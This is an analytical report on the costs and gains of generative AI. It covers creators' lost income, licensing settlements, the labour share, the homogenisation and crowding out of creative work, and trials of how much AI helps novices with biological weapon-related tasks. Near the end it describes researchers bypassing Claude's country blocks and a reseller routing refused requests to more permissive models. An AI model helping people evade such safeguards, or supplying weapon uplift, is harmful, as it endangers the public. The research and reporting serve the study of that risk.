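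Many economists prefer to give every dollar equal weight, whoever gains or loses it, and let taxes and benefits help the losers. That is sensible where governments do this. Where they don't, the illustrators go uncompensated, and the unweighted total doesn't reflect this.

This makes lost pay a poor measure of society's loss when comparing creative job displacement with weapons misuse. In the example, the net effect per dollar of lost pay ranges from an unweighted gain of $1.39 to a weighted loss of 78 cents.

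### How much users gain

*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) gives the best-known estimate of what users gain. The researchers asked about 1,900 American users of AI chatbots whether they would give up all such tools for a month for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from seven between $1 and $500. The researchers used the share who accepted each sum to estimate that the average user would need $124.50. Multiplied by 115 million users and 12 months, this is a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in mid-2025. More recently, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* (2026) reported that the value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so any growth in the total came from new users.

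The median user would have accepted about $11, so a minority with very high valuations accounts for most of the total. A total is the number of people times the mean, so the mean is the right figure to use. A blogger, stevenc81, calculated that using the median instead would reduce the $172 billion to $16 billion. The blogger is right that the answer depends on the highest valuations, which are the least reliable because the offers were hypothetical and respondents lost nothing by turning down $500. About 12% did turn it down, and since the calculation stops at $500, the total could also be too low.

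Most of this surplus does not come from replacing creative workers. Among the respondents, 83% used the tools to look for information, 54% for writing and 36% for pictures, sound or video. After accounting for other differences between people, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant link between how highly someone valued the tools and whether they used them for writing or for pictures, sound or video. Comparing the whole $172 billion with illustrators' losses would overstate the gains from cheaper art, because the total includes the value of uses such as finding recipes and getting help with homework.

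The AI companies seem to keep only a small part of the gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the surplus with the estimated $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide spent on the tools in 2025. That figure leaves out what businesses pay, which may be a large share of the companies' income. The researchers also cite the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators kept only about 3% of the social returns from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. In the invented example, the AI company keeps about 4.5% of the winners' gains.

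### The projected loss of a quarter of creators' income

In February 2026 UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, warned that by 2028 musicians could lose 24% of their revenue and audiovisual creators 21% (UN News, 2026). The same percentages appeared in *Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI* (2024), a press release from CISAC, the international confederation of the societies that collect royalties for composers, screenwriters and other creators.

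Jordi Baltà Portolés explained in a Creatives Unite interview, *We Need A Stronger Recognition Of Culture In International Frameworks*, that the UNESCO report quotes the study behind CISAC's release. The two match because they use the same projection, which CISAC commissioned, so the match is not independent confirmation.

PMP Strategy's *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024) estimated what creators earned in 2023 from each source, such as streaming or background music, and projected it to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist. The consultants then multiplied each amount by a "cannibalisation rate", the share they expected AI output to replace. They drew on about 50 interviews and on workshops, and validated their assumptions with CISAC and the collecting societies.

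The 24% is a loss compared with a future without AI, not the fall from today's income that the UN News wording suggests. If musicians' royalties would otherwise have grown by 30%, losing 24% of the higher amount would leave them with almost exactly what they earn now. For music, the calculation covers only money that passes through collecting societies, so it leaves out income such as concert fees.

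The projection depends most on its cannibalisation rates, which are judgements that interested parties helped to make. CISAC says it commissioned the study to show the "enormous value" that copyright works bring to AI companies. This doesn't make the projection wrong, and PMP Strategy describes it as independent. But it is a forecast from 2024, so it isn't evidence of what creators have lost so far.

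*Global economic study shows human creators’ future at risk from generative AI*, a release from the German collecting society GEMA, also put the cumulative loss over five years at €22 billion, €10 billion of it in music. Even if this figure were exactly right, it would measure lost revenue, and one would still have to subtract what film producers, advertisers and listeners save to find the net loss.

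### Who gets the payments

Some of the AI companies' money returns to the creative trades through legal settlements and licences, though licences vary in whom they pay. In PMP Strategy's comparison of three tools as they stood in 2024, the music generator Suno paid nothing for its training data. Its rival Jen had trained on licensed catalogues but had no agreement with creators' representatives. Genario, a screenwriting tool, had a licence with SACD, the French society for audiovisual authors, to pay writers for the use of their work in training.

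Publishers often sign the larger deals with AI companies. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that its owner, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million over five years for letting OpenAI use its newspapers' content. How much of that reaches the journalists depends on the publisher. The book publisher HarperCollins did ask its authors for permission that year, and offered some of them $2,500 a title for a three-year licence to an AI company, with an equal sum for itself.

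The largest single payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A US judge gave final approval in July 2026. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), the settlement covers only how the company acquired and copied the books in the past, so authors can still sue over what its models produce. The settlement therefore doesn't compensate anyone for lost work, although news reports often mention it alongside displacement.

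Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from a blog that warns authors about bad deals, puts the payout at about $3,127 a book. Lawyers' fees, expenses, administration and small awards to the three lead plaintiffs take about $122 million, and the remaining $1.378 billion is divided among the 440,490 books that someone claimed. For most books, the author and publisher split the payout equally by default while their contract is in force, which leaves the author about $1,560 before tax. An author whose contract has ended can keep the whole sum.

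The equal split was controversial from the start. An earlier judge in the case delayed preliminary approval partly because of questions about how authors and publishers would divide the money (Publishers Weekly, 2025). A publisher with many titles does very well under the split. Writer Beware calculated that Bloomsbury, with 14,087 titles, stood to receive about $21 million.

Many creative workers get nothing from the settlement. It left out books whose copyright nobody had registered in time, including some whose authors had relied on the publisher to do it. Translators and cover artists with no share in a book's copyright have no claim either, and the settlement doesn't cover most of the illustrators who reported losing commissions. Payments are also based on the number of titles rather than the harm suffered. An author with 20 eligible novels who has lost no sales to AI receives 20 times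 as much as an author with one eligible book who has lost all their copywriting work.

Those who qualify would receive a one-off payment of $1,560, which is less than many British illustrators reported losing to AI in a single year. Appeals filed in August 2026 could delay the payment.

### Workers' falling share of income

US workers' share of income fell to a record low in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). This share is the part of the value businesses produce that workers receive as pay and benefits. Most of the rest goes to owners as profit, interest and rent.

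Workers' share of US national income began falling long before generative AI, so the record low does not prove that AI is already moving income from workers to shareholders. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) puts the share at 63.9% in early 2000, and *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) reports that it has mostly stayed between 54% and 57% since 2010. Most of the fall came more than a decade before ChatGPT. Barr said in a November speech, described in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026), that changes in how statisticians divide income between labour and capital explain part of the decline. But the share has fallen especially steeply over the past year, which is consistent with AI having some effect.

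Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, thinks the productivity gains behind the gap between wages and profits largely predate the AI boom. *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his alternative explanations, including a decade of older automation and less hiring after the pandemic.

Creative displacement is far too small to explain the fall in the US labour share. Assume that creative workers receive 4% of all US pay, which is probably an overestimate, and that they have lost a tenth of that pay to AI. If all the lost pay became profit, the labour share would fall by about 0.2 percentage points. It fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026 alone, and has fallen by about 11 points since 2000.

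AI may also be lowering the labour share by changing where money is invested. Krugman (2026) argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that spending on data centres is crowding out investment in housing and factories. Data centres employ very few people for their cost, so this shift lowers demand for workers even if AI replaces no one. If Krugman is right, AI is hurting electricians and builders who have never competed with it, but this harm is separate from an illustrator's lost commissions.

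### Will the gains spread?

The results of the worked example depend on the $5 price. If one company controlled the market and charged $400, the existing buyers would save only $100 each, the company would keep $399,000, and the new users would buy nothing. The illustrators would still lose $500,000. Competition between AI companies affects who gets the money illustrators lose and whether new users can afford a picture, but it does little for the illustrators.

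Economists who expect AI to concentrate wealth doubt that competition will last or that wages will keep up. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argued in *Power and Progress* (2023) that the gains from technology have spread widely only when workers had bargaining power and new machines created tasks for people. In the early Industrial Revolution, British output grew for decades while most workers' wages barely rose. In 2019, Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz described two ways AI could increase inequality. Innovators can earn more than their costs, and new technology can change wages and other prices in ways that hurt people who had no part in developing it. Korinek and Stiglitz also argued that everyone could gain if redistribution were cheap enough, so their pessimism is mostly about whether politics will allow it.

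In his July speech, Barr adds an argument from a 2025 paper by Korinek and Jai Vipra. Building strong models takes enormous amounts of data and computing power, which favours the largest companies. AI also helps its owners develop the next model, so the leading companies may pull further ahead.

Acemoglu also expects the total gain to be small. His 2025 estimate, reported in the review *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, is that AI will raise productivity by less than 0.66% over ten years. He multiplies the share of the economy made up of tasks that AI can do by the saving on each task. For example, if AI cut costs by 13% in tasks worth 5% of the economy, the gain would be 0.65%. A gain that small would leave little to compensate anyone with. But the estimate now looks too low, because it assumes that AI can do few tasks and models have improved since it was made.

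Those who expect broad gains can point to falling prices and to the workers AI helps most. Barr cites an experiment in which AI cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40% and improved quality by 18%, with the biggest improvements among those who had done worst without it. Barr also described, but did not predict, a future in which AI becomes a cheap commodity and small businesses gain access to skills they could never afford. In the November speech, Barr also noted "relatively little displacement" of workers so far, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

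National productivity figures have begun to give the optimists some support. In March 2026, Alex Imas wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the latest figures showed signs of gains from AI, unlike earlier ones. Brynjolfsson had already reached the same view, but The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* notes that the data are noisy, that spending on data centres could explain the growth, and that he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

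Broad gains may not reach creative workers. The strongest freelancers on Upwork lost the most, possibly because AI helps weaker writers. A displaced copywriter also benefits from using these tools, but the median user's gain is about $11 a month, or less than $140 a year, which would not replace one $500 commission.

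## What does culture lose or gain?

Readers can lose something if novels become more alike or good ones become harder to find, and figures for artists' income would not show that loss. Critics of generative AI make four claims of this kind: works are growing more alike, the volume of machine output is making human work hard to find, beginners are losing the jobs in which artists learn, and human authorship is worth something in itself. The evidence is quite good for the first two claims and poor for the third. The fourth is only partly a matter of evidence.

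### Are works becoming more alike?

Most research on this question starts from an experiment in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). People wrote short stories online, and some of them could get story ideas from a language model. Evaluators found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers improved most. But these stories were more similar to each other than the stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compared this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the model's ideas while the range of new stories narrows.

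Researchers measure similarity by using a program to turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Wan and Kalman (2025) report in *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* that similarity on this measure rose by 10.7% among writers who had access to one AI idea and by 8.9% among those who had access to five.

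The likely cause is that a model gives similar answers when many people ask it similar things. Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, asked people and a model why the stars might be disappearing one by one. One person suggested that the world is an illusion and its artist is erasing the stars. Another blamed a huge cloud, and a third blamed aliens who suck out the stars' energy. In all three AI answers printed beside these, something made of dark matter moves across the galaxy.

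The results of other experiments mostly agree with Doshi and Hauser's. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six measurements from about 1,000 participants and found that AI help reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect but one based on few measurements. The most extreme result was in a toy-design task described in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*, with only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas being unique, compared with 100% of the human ideas.

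Wan and Kalman think much of the effect came from the design of the original experiment, which gave every writer ideas from the same prompt. When they repeated it with ideas from ten invented characters, such as a comedy lover from the Caribbean, the stories were no more alike than those of unaided writers. With only 97 stories, they could easily have missed a modest effect. But *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports a similar result. Similarity among AI-written texts fell from 0.682 to 0.580 when each prompt included an individual author's biography, and the AI texts were then more varied within a genre than the human ones.

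The effect also depends on how many people use the AI. Nguyen and colleagues define diversity as the average difference between two works picked at random. If a share x of people use AI, both works are AI-assisted with probability x², both are unaided with probability (1 − x)², and otherwise there is one of each. So

diversity = (1 − x)² × H + x² × A + 2x(1 − x) × M

where H is the average difference between two unaided works, A between two AI-assisted works, and M between one of each. Suppose H is 0.60, A is 0.30 and M is 0.65. Diversity is 0.60 when nobody uses AI, 0.606 when a tenth of people do, 0.55 at a half and 0.30 when everyone does. A few users add a new kind of work to the mix, and the harm comes when nearly everyone draws on the same source.

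Keeping people involved helps preserve diversity, though results differ on where they help most. Nguyen and colleagues found that diversity held up best when the AI supplied ideas and people wrote the final text. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed stories along a chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. In an otherwise all-AI chain, a human planner made the stories more varied without making them less creative, while a human reviser made them more varied but less creative.

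AI therefore makes works more alike when people use it in the easiest way. They can avoid much of this with a little effort, though it is less clear how many will. The effect on published work is probably smaller than in these experiments, because participants write a few sentences on a set task, whereas a novelist picks her own subject.

### How much machine output do people actually see?

An AI track that nobody plays does little harm to culture, so upload counts can be misleading. Deezer, a music streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, Wendel reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). For *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an AI detector on the full text of 14,419 self-published novels and matched the novels to Amazon sales. The search-marketing firm Graphite counted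 web articles in *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, and eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans* gives the firm's figures for search results.

| Work | AI share of what is on offer | AI share of what people play, buy or find |
|---|---|---|
| Music on Deezer, 2026 | over 50% of new tracks on peak days | 1% to 3% of streams |
| Self-published genre novels, 2023 to 2026 | 20% of titles | 12% of sales |
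| Web articles | about 50% of new articles | 14% of top-ranking Google pages (2025) |

The rows use different definitions. The Deezer figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks, while a novel counts if the detector attributes more than a quarter of its text to AI.

Real listening to AI music on Deezer is probably even lower than the table suggests. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. If that is still true, genuine plays of AI tracks could be less than 0.5% of all streams. But Deezer keeps these tracks out of its recommendations, so its users may hear fewer of them than users of other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57% of about 53,000 people who joined from other services in October already had at least one AI track in their libraries. One track isn't much if the library holds hundreds of songs. Deezer also sells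 its detection software, so it gains if people worry about AI music.

Crowding out looks most serious in books. The 12% in the table is a three-year average, and by mid-2026 novels with substantial AI text made up about 20% of sales. Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the first 90 days of revenue for novels with no AI text. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres and rose by 35% in the other, fantasy, supernatural and horror fiction, which AI reached latest and least. Crowding out would produce this pattern, though readers' tastes could have shifted between genres for other reasons.

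*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026) found that monthly book releases tripled between 2022 and late 2025, while authors who were already active kept up their output of books written without AI. This does not rule out a fall in authors' income, because an author can publish as often as before and earn less from each book.

Much of the AI text on the web is on sites few people visit. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated that about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited by August 2026. The share was 11.6% on the sites with the most important links pointing to them and 27.5% on the least connected ones, such as those of small businesses. All such counts depend on detectors, whose accuracy varies sharply with how someone produced the text (*Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 2026).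 Many articles also mix human and AI writing (Axios, *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, 2026), so the figure of "half of new articles" is less exact than it sounds.

Crowding out can also leave the audience better off. Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied an online marketplace for images and found that AI images displaced human-made ones, much as illustrators on Pixiv posted less after an image generator arrived. But the images on sale also became better and more varied. This is a gain if all that matters is what buyers can find, so calling it a cultural loss requires arguing that human authorship matters too.

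### Who trains the next generation?

In film, games and animation, many artists learn on the job by doing the dull parts of paid work. A junior at a game studio draws barrels and background trees, and a senior artist corrects the drawings. If AI draws the barrels, the studio saves a salary but also stops training someone who might have become its art director. No single studio has much reason to pay for that training, because the artist may take her skills to a competitor.

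The damage would take years to appear. Suppose a trade takes on 100 beginners a year, who each need ten years to become senior artists and then work for another twenty, so it has 2,000 senior artists. If the intake drops to 60, there will still be 2,000 ten years later. The number then falls by 40 a year until it reaches 1,200. Good image generators have existed for only about four years, so having plenty of experienced artists today is no evidence that the worry is mistaken.

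Signs of weaker demand for beginners in Japan's game industry and for early-career writers give some support to the first step of this argument, but it is conjecture that fewer people will master these crafts as a result. Marella, Erukude and Veluru (2025), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Traditional Art Forms*, suggest that young artists may not bother to learn difficult skills if a program gives similar results. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* describes a "diminishment thesis" on which reliance on AI erodes creative ability. Both are predictions. The closest thing to a test is a 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues, which Nguyen and colleagues cite as evidence that people's work stays more alike after they stop using AI. That would be worrying, but it would not show a shortage of trained artists.

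People can also learn creative work outside junior jobs. Most novelists, for example, learned while doing something else for a living. The worry about lost training is therefore more plausible for animation than for poetry. AI may also replace some of the teaching it takes away. Marella and colleagues describe a trial in which dance students who practised with an AI tutor for two weeks improved about as much as they would have with a teacher present.

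### Does it matter that a person made it?

Someone who treasured a condolence letter would probably value it less after learning that a chatbot had written it, even though the words were the same. Many people feel the same about a song or a novel, because they want to know that somebody meant it.

Blind tests can't settle whether they are right, because the judges don't know who made what. Such tests can check the related belief that human work is better and that readers would notice the difference. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared 28 writers, nearly all from leading US creative writing programmes, with three language models. Each had to write a passage of 200 to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors. The same writers then judged unlabelled pairs of passages as experts, alongside 131 ordinary readers.

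When the models had only a prompt, the experts preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. The ordinary readers preferred AI in both cases. Imitating an author for a page or less suits a model trained on everything that author wrote, so the result doesn't show that AI can write a novel with a voice of its own. But it is now very hard to argue that a machine can't write good prose.

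The researchers later told the writers which passages were AI-generated and interviewed 21 of them. Many had lost confidence in their own taste. Some decided that the point of writing was the process and the intention, not the quality of the result. This is the only version of the claim that a blind test cannot refute, though it may look like a convenient retreat.

Listeners do no better with music. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, people heard two songs made by AI and one by humans, and 97% could not tell which were which. If passing meant classifying all three correctly, people did worse than chance, since random guessing would pass one time in eight.

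Studies of AI labels test more directly how much people value human authorship, and their results conflict. Marella and colleagues cite research in which people valued a work of visual art and its artist less if they learned that AI had helped make it. But labels made no detectable difference to the buyers in Conlon and Schwardmann's game experiment. Perhaps the results differ because people buy a painting partly for its connection to the painter, whereas they buy a game to play it.

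When asked, people say that authorship matters. In the 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries that Wendel reports, 80% wanted labels on AI music. A majority (54%) found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to make a whole track with little human involvement, though 45% would accept AI for production and mixing. But only 41% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music, and 61% would listen to it at least once out of curiosity. By the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that hides such music, and the share of users who turn it on will be better evidence than any survey answer. Book sales can't yet show whether readers would avoid AI, because none of the 14,419 novels disclosed whether AI had helped to write it.

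### What people gain

Far more people can now make art. Someone who plays no instrument can hum a tune and have software turn it into a finished piece, and someone who cannot hold a brush can make a picture. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, AI ideas helped the weakest story writers most.

Readers may gain as well, even though the average new book has become worse. If a category gets three times as many releases, its 200th-best book can be better than before while the average falls, because there are more attempts. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of Reimers and Waldfogel's work, reports that quality rose among books ranked below the top 100 each month but did not clearly rise within the top 100. If average quality had fallen without any increase in releases, consumer surplus from books would have dropped by 13%. With the extra releases, it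 rose by about 5%.

Reimers and Waldfogel have repeatedly changed their estimate of how much AI books raise consumer surplus. In January 2026, in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, they thought the gain could eventually reach a quarter to a half. A later version put it at 7% for 2025, and in the latest they write that AI books raised consumer surplus "only modestly". Even that may overstate the gain. In the kind of model they use, an extra book can never make readers worse off, so the estimate leaves out any harm from clutter.

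### Why cultural loss has no accepted unit

Cultural loss is harder to measure than lost pay or deaths because people disagree about what it consists of. Each available measure covers only one part of it. A diversity score measures how much works differ but not how good they are, so random words would score very well. Human work's share of sales or streams measures how much attention it gets, not whether it deserves that attention. Consumer surplus covers only people who buy or use the work.

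Economists can estimate what something is worth even to people who may never use it by asking a sample of the public how much extra tax they would pay to keep it. In 1997, the Danish economist Trine Bille Hansen published such a survey about the Royal Theatre in Copenhagen. Danes valued the theatre at no less than its public subsidy, and even people who never went were willing to pay for it. Researchers could use the same method to estimate how much the public values keeping human illustrators or novelists at work.

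People's answers about how much they would pay would be very uncertain. If 250 million American adults would each pay $5 a year, the total is $1.25 billion, and at $50 it is $12.5 billion. Few people have thought about the question, so changing its wording could easily move their answers from one figure to the other. Rich people can also offer more than poor people who care just as much, and people not yet born can offer nothing.

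Taste is a harder problem because people learn it from the culture around them. A generation that grows up with mostly machine-made songs may be happy with them and unwilling to pay anything to bring back human-made ones. A survey would then show zero loss, but researchers could not tell from that result whether nothing of value had gone or whether people no longer knew what they were missing.

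## How much does AI help someone who wants to build a weapon?

Very few people have ever attempted a biological attack, so researchers can't compare attackers who used AI with attackers who didn't. Instead, they give some volunteers a chatbot and internet access, and others only internet access. Both groups work on tasks that someone building a weapon would also face, either on paper or with harmless materials, and the difference in their performance is called uplift.

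### The early trials

In January 2024, the research institute RAND published a study in which small teams spent up to seven weeks planning imaginary biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were. OpenAI published a similar test the same month, with 50 biologists who held doctorates and 50 students. GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

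These results fit the view of sceptics at the time, who thought a chatbot could tell a bad actor nothing that a search engine couldn't. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, disagrees in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, because a chatbot also pulls scattered information together. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, still counts the early controlled studies as limited evidence of uplift. That is fair for GPT-4, but the studies tested models that are now several generations old.

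### Two trials from February 2026

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months, sometimes with AI and sometimes without. The other 47 knew some science and programming, and most of them did one long computing task each, either with AI or without.

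The novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, but this ratio doesn't show how many answers they got right. Someone who goes from 5% of answers right to 20% has improved fourfold and is still wrong most of the time. On three of the four tests with expert scores, the novices with AI also beat the experts, who had the internet but no AI. This comparison favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

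AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices' answers therefore included only part of what the models could provide, and some novices would have scored higher by copying the model's answer.

The other trial took place in a working laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, the volunteers attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless one. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no instructions. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group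 had produced them.

| | Computer-based trial | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 57 | 153 |
| Time | up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours |
| Main result | 4.16 times as accurate with AI | 5.2% finished the three core tasks with AI, 6.6% without |
| Ratio of AI group to internet group (95% range) | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The laboratory result is much weaker evidence than the headline percentages suggest, because only four of 77 people with AI and five of 76 without it finished. Two more finishers would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and the specialists and experienced forecasters they surveyed had expected 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Hong and colleagues therefore warn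 that low completion in both groups limits what anyone can conclude from the main result.

The results for individual steps are somewhat clearer. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In one core task, growing human cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one planned beforehand.

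In the laboratory trial, AI probably helped a little and almost certainly didn't help fourfold, so "AI did not help" is the wrong summary. The top of the laboratory trial's range is just below the bottom of the computer trial's range, so the gap between the two is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Why knowledge tests and bench work diverge

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as how to keep a culture sterile or tell by eye whether cells are healthy. The laboratory trial gives this explanation some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, presumably because a video can show someone doing the procedure. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work.

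But tacit knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The cell-growing task was supposed to depend on it heavily, yet more than half of the volunteers managed it even without AI. They did much worse at assembling DNA, which depends more on working out the right choices beforehand. The models often got those choices wrong, giving incorrect sequences and recommending the wrong materials. People with AI first requested materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the correct ones.

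Novices also have trouble noticing such mistakes. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, and an expert who gets a bad answer can often recognize it. The volunteers in the laboratory had to work out what to ask and then judge the reply. Their confidence in AI fell between the second week and the eighth, while people without access to it came to believe more strongly that it would have helped them.

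Time may matter as well. If AI quadrupled a person's chance of finding a sound plan without improving their manual skill, about four times as many people should have finished with AI as without it, unless those without AI also found sound plans eventually. Over eight weeks, many of them probably could. If so, AI mostly saves search time, which matters a lot in a test lasting hours but less in a project lasting months. Nobody has tested this directly, but it is consistent with the six days saved on growing cells.

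The models in the laboratory trial dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 reached the volunteers only about two weeks before the end. Better models would change little if the main obstacle was a lack of tacit knowledge, but newer models may already have removed much of the obstacle if it was wrong answers about DNA. Hong and colleagues mention specialised systems released since the trial that make far fewer such errors, and they caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

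The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the volunteers were given a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to set one up or obtain restricted materials. It was harder in other ways, because they could not study at home or ask a knowledgeable friend, both of which a real attacker could do.

### What the newest models can do

Recent models do extremely well on written tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest flagship scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions on which expert virologists score 21.6%. The model scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, and SecureBio saw no sudden jump in biological ability. The score excludes questions the model refused to answer.

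High scores on this test don't reliably show how much a model helps novices in the laboratory. OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it in spring 2025, as Transformer reported. The model was also among those available in the laboratory trial that summer, but access to them evidently didn't help more novices complete the work.

Exercises in which people use a model on a long research problem are more informative. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran one for the system card of Claude Mythos 5.2, the report on tests and risks that it published with the model in November. According to passages quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), graders estimated that the work people did with the model in 16 hours would have taken 15 working days without it. The estimate for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Most participants thought they could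 not have finished in that time without help.

Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at searching the literature and at computation, but it kept mistaking small variations on existing work for new ideas. The time savings are the graders' estimates, which are less reliable than a comparison with teams that had no AI. Mowshowitz thinks this added help is unlikely to have been decisive, but doubts that such exercises would give warning before a model arrives whose help is decisive.

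According to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic now assumes that several of its models could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known biological or chemical weapons. It does not assume the same about new weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic judged that the model's weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. The company had been more concerned in June, when it wrote that Claude Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

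Anthropic made these judgements about its own product, partly out of caution. They still differ greatly from what the 2024 trials seemed to support, and the company has no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that makes it restrict its own models. The outside reviewers asked for more tests with human participants and for independent risk assessments, which seems right given how badly the written tests predicted the laboratory results.

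An AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps by itself, could do some of the work rather than only coach a person through it. According to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), a RAND team has been studying whether agents lower the expertise that a weapon requires. For ordinary science, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in which an agent has to interpret raw laboratory data, including the ambiguous images and failed experiments that tidy exam questions leave out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that outside testers also measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow, using harmless organisms, GPT-6.2 Astra could complete alone. An agent that reads the results and picks the next step would remove much of the novice's problem of not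 knowing what to ask, but a person or robot would still have to handle the cells.

### Five worrying cases at Anthropic

Experiments on volunteers don't show whether anyone with access to dangerous material uses AI in this way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research that the company found worrying enough to investigate. In each, researchers had bypassed the blocks that keep people in certain countries from using Claude.

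Two of the cases involved work that could make a virus more dangerous. In one, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters confined the work to its weakest models, and the company judged that they gave mostly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In the other case, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on the chikungunya virus, and the service the researchers used to reach Claude began sending refused questions to more permissive models from other companies.

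Claude Opus 5 took about an hour to draft a third user's entire grant application on relatives of the smallpox virus. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, mostly in projects with medical aims. Anthropic's filters let nearly all of that work through because the company had designed them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop scientists from studying new compounds.

The people involved were working scientists, and Anthropic does not assert that any of them meant harm. It withheld the countries and institutions, so outsiders can't check its interpretation of the cases. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, doubts that the cases reveal a weapons programme. He told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that the pathogens are public health threats where they circulate, so studying them is not suspicious in itself, and that armies, including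 the American one, fund research on diseases that endanger their troops. Hidden accounts could indicate secrecy, or scientists who want the best tools for their careers. A second expert, who spoke to Gounder anonymously, also found the cases compatible with legitimate research.

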